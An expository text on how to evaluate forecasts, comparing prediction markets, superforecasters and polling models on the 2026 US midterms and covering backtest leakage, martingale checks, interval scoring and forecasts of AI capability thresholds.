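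A calibration check compares forecast probabilities with how often the predicted outcomes happen. NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* reports that Kalshi's head of communications cited a Washington Post analysis of 2,000 primary-election markets, in which candidates given a 75% chance won about 75% of the time. This is evidence that traders' prices can be read as probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't show that prices are informative, because giving every candidate in a two-way race a 50% chance would also be calibrated.

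Good Judgment, which organises superforecasters, also graded its own forecasts. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, based on forecasts for 16 races made the day before the election. Both figures assume that the Democrat wins Alaska, which was still too close to call, and a Republican win there would widen the gap. About 40% of the gap comes from Iowa, where the Democrat won after the superforecasters gave him a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost, the gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

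Morris says his model was also better calibrated than the race raters, but the comparison depends on what probability the grader assigns to a rating like "leans Democratic".

Markets and polling models also draw on one another. Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026) cites an analysis in which the gap between markets and two polling models on Senate control averaged 7.3 points from September 1 but was 2.9 on election morning. Decision Desk HQ uses market prices in its model, according to WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026). Nate Silver replied to Mansour that polls and models had provided the direction and traders had been smart enough to trust them. The final scores therefore can't show how well the markets would have done without the models.

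### Testing a model on past elections

A backtest runs a model on past events using only the data available at the time, so a forecaster can check the model without waiting decades for outcomes. FiftyPlusOne backtested its model on the elections from 2012 to 2024. The candidates it favoured lost 83 of 2,129 races, and its Brier scores were 0.029 for the House and 0.049 for the Senate.

A model's designers may already know the later data that a backtest hides from the model. FiftyPlusOne's modellers chose some of their rules after seeing past results, and Morris had already built several models on much of the same history. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model before the test. FiftyPlusOne says that a few more months of "tinkering" might increase accuracy. It probably would on those elections, but each adjustment kept because it improves the backtest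 makes the backtest a worse guide to the next election.

The small number of elections makes this worse. The backtest covers 2,129 races but only seven elections, and the 1,959 House races come from the last five, so they contain only five national errors. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true typical national error of three points. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to have an error of only about 1.5 points over seven elections. Versions of one model make similar errors, so the best one would still look more accurate than it is, but by less.

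An excellent backtest can be a warning. In Senate races where it gave the leader at least a 65% chance, FiftyPlusOne's model never picked the wrong winner. But if a model is calibrated, its 80% favourites should lose one race in five, and 20 such favourites would all win only about 1% of the time if the results were independent. A perfect record could mean that the probabilities were too cautious, or that the designer fitted the model to these particular elections. It could also be luck, because errors shared across races make such streaks more common.

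A designer can reduce leakage by setting aside some elections and looking at them only once, after finishing the model. But seven cycles leave few elections to set aside, and a designer who follows politics already remembers the results. The 2026 midterms were the first test of FiftyPlusOne's model that its designers could not have known in advance. *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (Morris, 2026) reported that Democrats would win at least 55 Senate seats, compared with the model's median forecast of 53. That was a good result, inside the model's stated interval, but it was only one test.

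### Checks that don't need the event

Forecasters of AI thresholds often can't backtest their forecasts because the event has never happened. They can still check whether a forecast is clear, whether it is consistent over time and how much it depends on any one source.

The terms of a forecast need to be fixed before the outcome is known. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Anyone grading the forecast now has to choose a meaning while knowing the outcome. A forecast about an AI system likewise needs its test conditions and judge fixed in writing beforehand.

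The standard for success should also be set before the result is known. While Americans were still voting, Fisher (2026) argued in *US midterms 2026* that people should judge the Democrats more by their vote share than by their seats, because new district boundaries might leave them with about 12 fewer seats. If he had proposed this after the results, it could have looked like an excuse.

Forecasters should also archive the forecast itself. Morris's posts give his model's final probability of Democrats winning the House as both 98% and 99%. The difference is trivial here, but if Republicans had won, the log score would have been 3.9 at 98% and 4.6 at 99%.

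One way to check a forecast of a one-off event is to watch how its probability changes over time. If a forecaster expects to say 80% next month, they should say 80% today. A probability that follows this rule is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its current value. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) points out that a swing from 90% to 10% should therefore be very unlikely, and that a method which regularly produces such swings has a problem.

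If forecasts are calibrated, one now at 90% has at most about an 11% chance of ever falling to 10%. Let *h* be that chance. The event fails to happen in 90% of the cases where the forecast falls that far, so 0.9*h* can't exceed the 10% chance of failure that the forecaster started with. Smaller movements are also limited. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the squared changes up to and including the final outcome should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecast that moves up or down by ten points every week for a year reaches 0.52 before the event. This check can expose overreaction to news, but a forecast that stays at a badly wrong 60% would pass it until the day of the event.

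If a forecaster gives 90% ranges, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside them. Detecting serious overconfidence takes around 20 independent questions. With that many, a calibrated forecaster would have 15 or fewer outcomes fall inside the ranges only 4% of the time, while a forecaster whose ranges really contain 70% of outcomes would do so 76% of the time. Very wide ranges would also pass this test, so a fair score penalizes width. For a 90% range, a proper score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range.

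**Dropping one source.** A forecaster can recalculate the forecast, leaving out one source at a time. The table shows the results for the illustrative blend of polls (+4 points), fundamentals (−2) and ratings (0) used earlier to explain FiftyPlusOne's model, again assuming independent errors.

| Sources used | Expected margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +2.5 | 84% |
| Without ratings | +2.8 | 85% |
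| Without fundamentals | +3.5 | 89% |
| Without polls | −1.3 | 39% |

The 84% depends largely on the polls, so anyone who doubts them should also doubt the forecast. The check does not test whether the polls are right. If all the sources share an error, dropping any one of them will barely change the forecast, making it look more reliable than it is.

A useful check drops the source of the data as well as the method. In Kokotajlo's simple model of coding uplift, METR's newer developer data and Anthropic's April staff survey, each used alone, give dates at least 20 months apart. But both dates use a doubling time that he based partly on staff surveys. Without those surveys, this method would have almost no evidence for how fast uplift is growing.

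### Is being right about next year evidence about the distant event?

Forecasters can also build a record on intermediate questions that resolve sooner, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about AI and biological risk already have. Most of the institute's first panel expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. The second panel overestimated how many novices with LLMs would complete the core laboratory tasks. Its median forecast was 27%, and only 5.2% did. Someone who concluded from the first result that experts underestimate AI, and raised every later forecast to compensate, would have made the novice forecast less accurate.

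The size of each miss also matters. About 77 novices had access to LLMs, so the forecast of 27% implied about 21 successes. There were four, a shortfall far larger than chance would explain. In the internet-only group, the forecast of 12% implied about nine successes and there were five, a shortfall that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

None of these outcomes tests the panels' main forecast, the chance of a catastrophic epidemic in 2028. The virology result shows that the first panel misjudged how quickly AI would pass a test, but not whether it misjudged how often people try to start epidemics or how often they would succeed.

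Evidence of skill on near-term questions weakens when it is applied to a distant event. As a rough example, suppose two forecasters are initially equally likely to be the better one, and their results on several near-term questions raise the probability that the first is better at such questions to 80%. If there is only a 50% chance that this skill carries over to the distant event, the probability that the first is also better there is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%. Grimmer and colleagues are more sceptical. They doubt that a record in sports or congressional races is much evidence of skill at forecasting presidential elections, even though congressional races are a similar kind of event.

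Accuracy on a near-term indicator is more likely to carry over to the event when the indicator is a step toward it. Accurate forecasts of how well AI will complete week-long software projects are probably some evidence that a forecaster can predict automated coding, because the same abilities are involved. Accurate forecasts of exam scores are weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict when companies will replace their engineers. Accuracy may also fail to carry over from short-range forecasts to long-range ones. In the Times analysis, the markets were the best forecaster of the election a few days ahead but not three months ahead. Forecasts of AI capability thresholds often look several years ahead, while most of the questions resolved so far covered much shorter periods.
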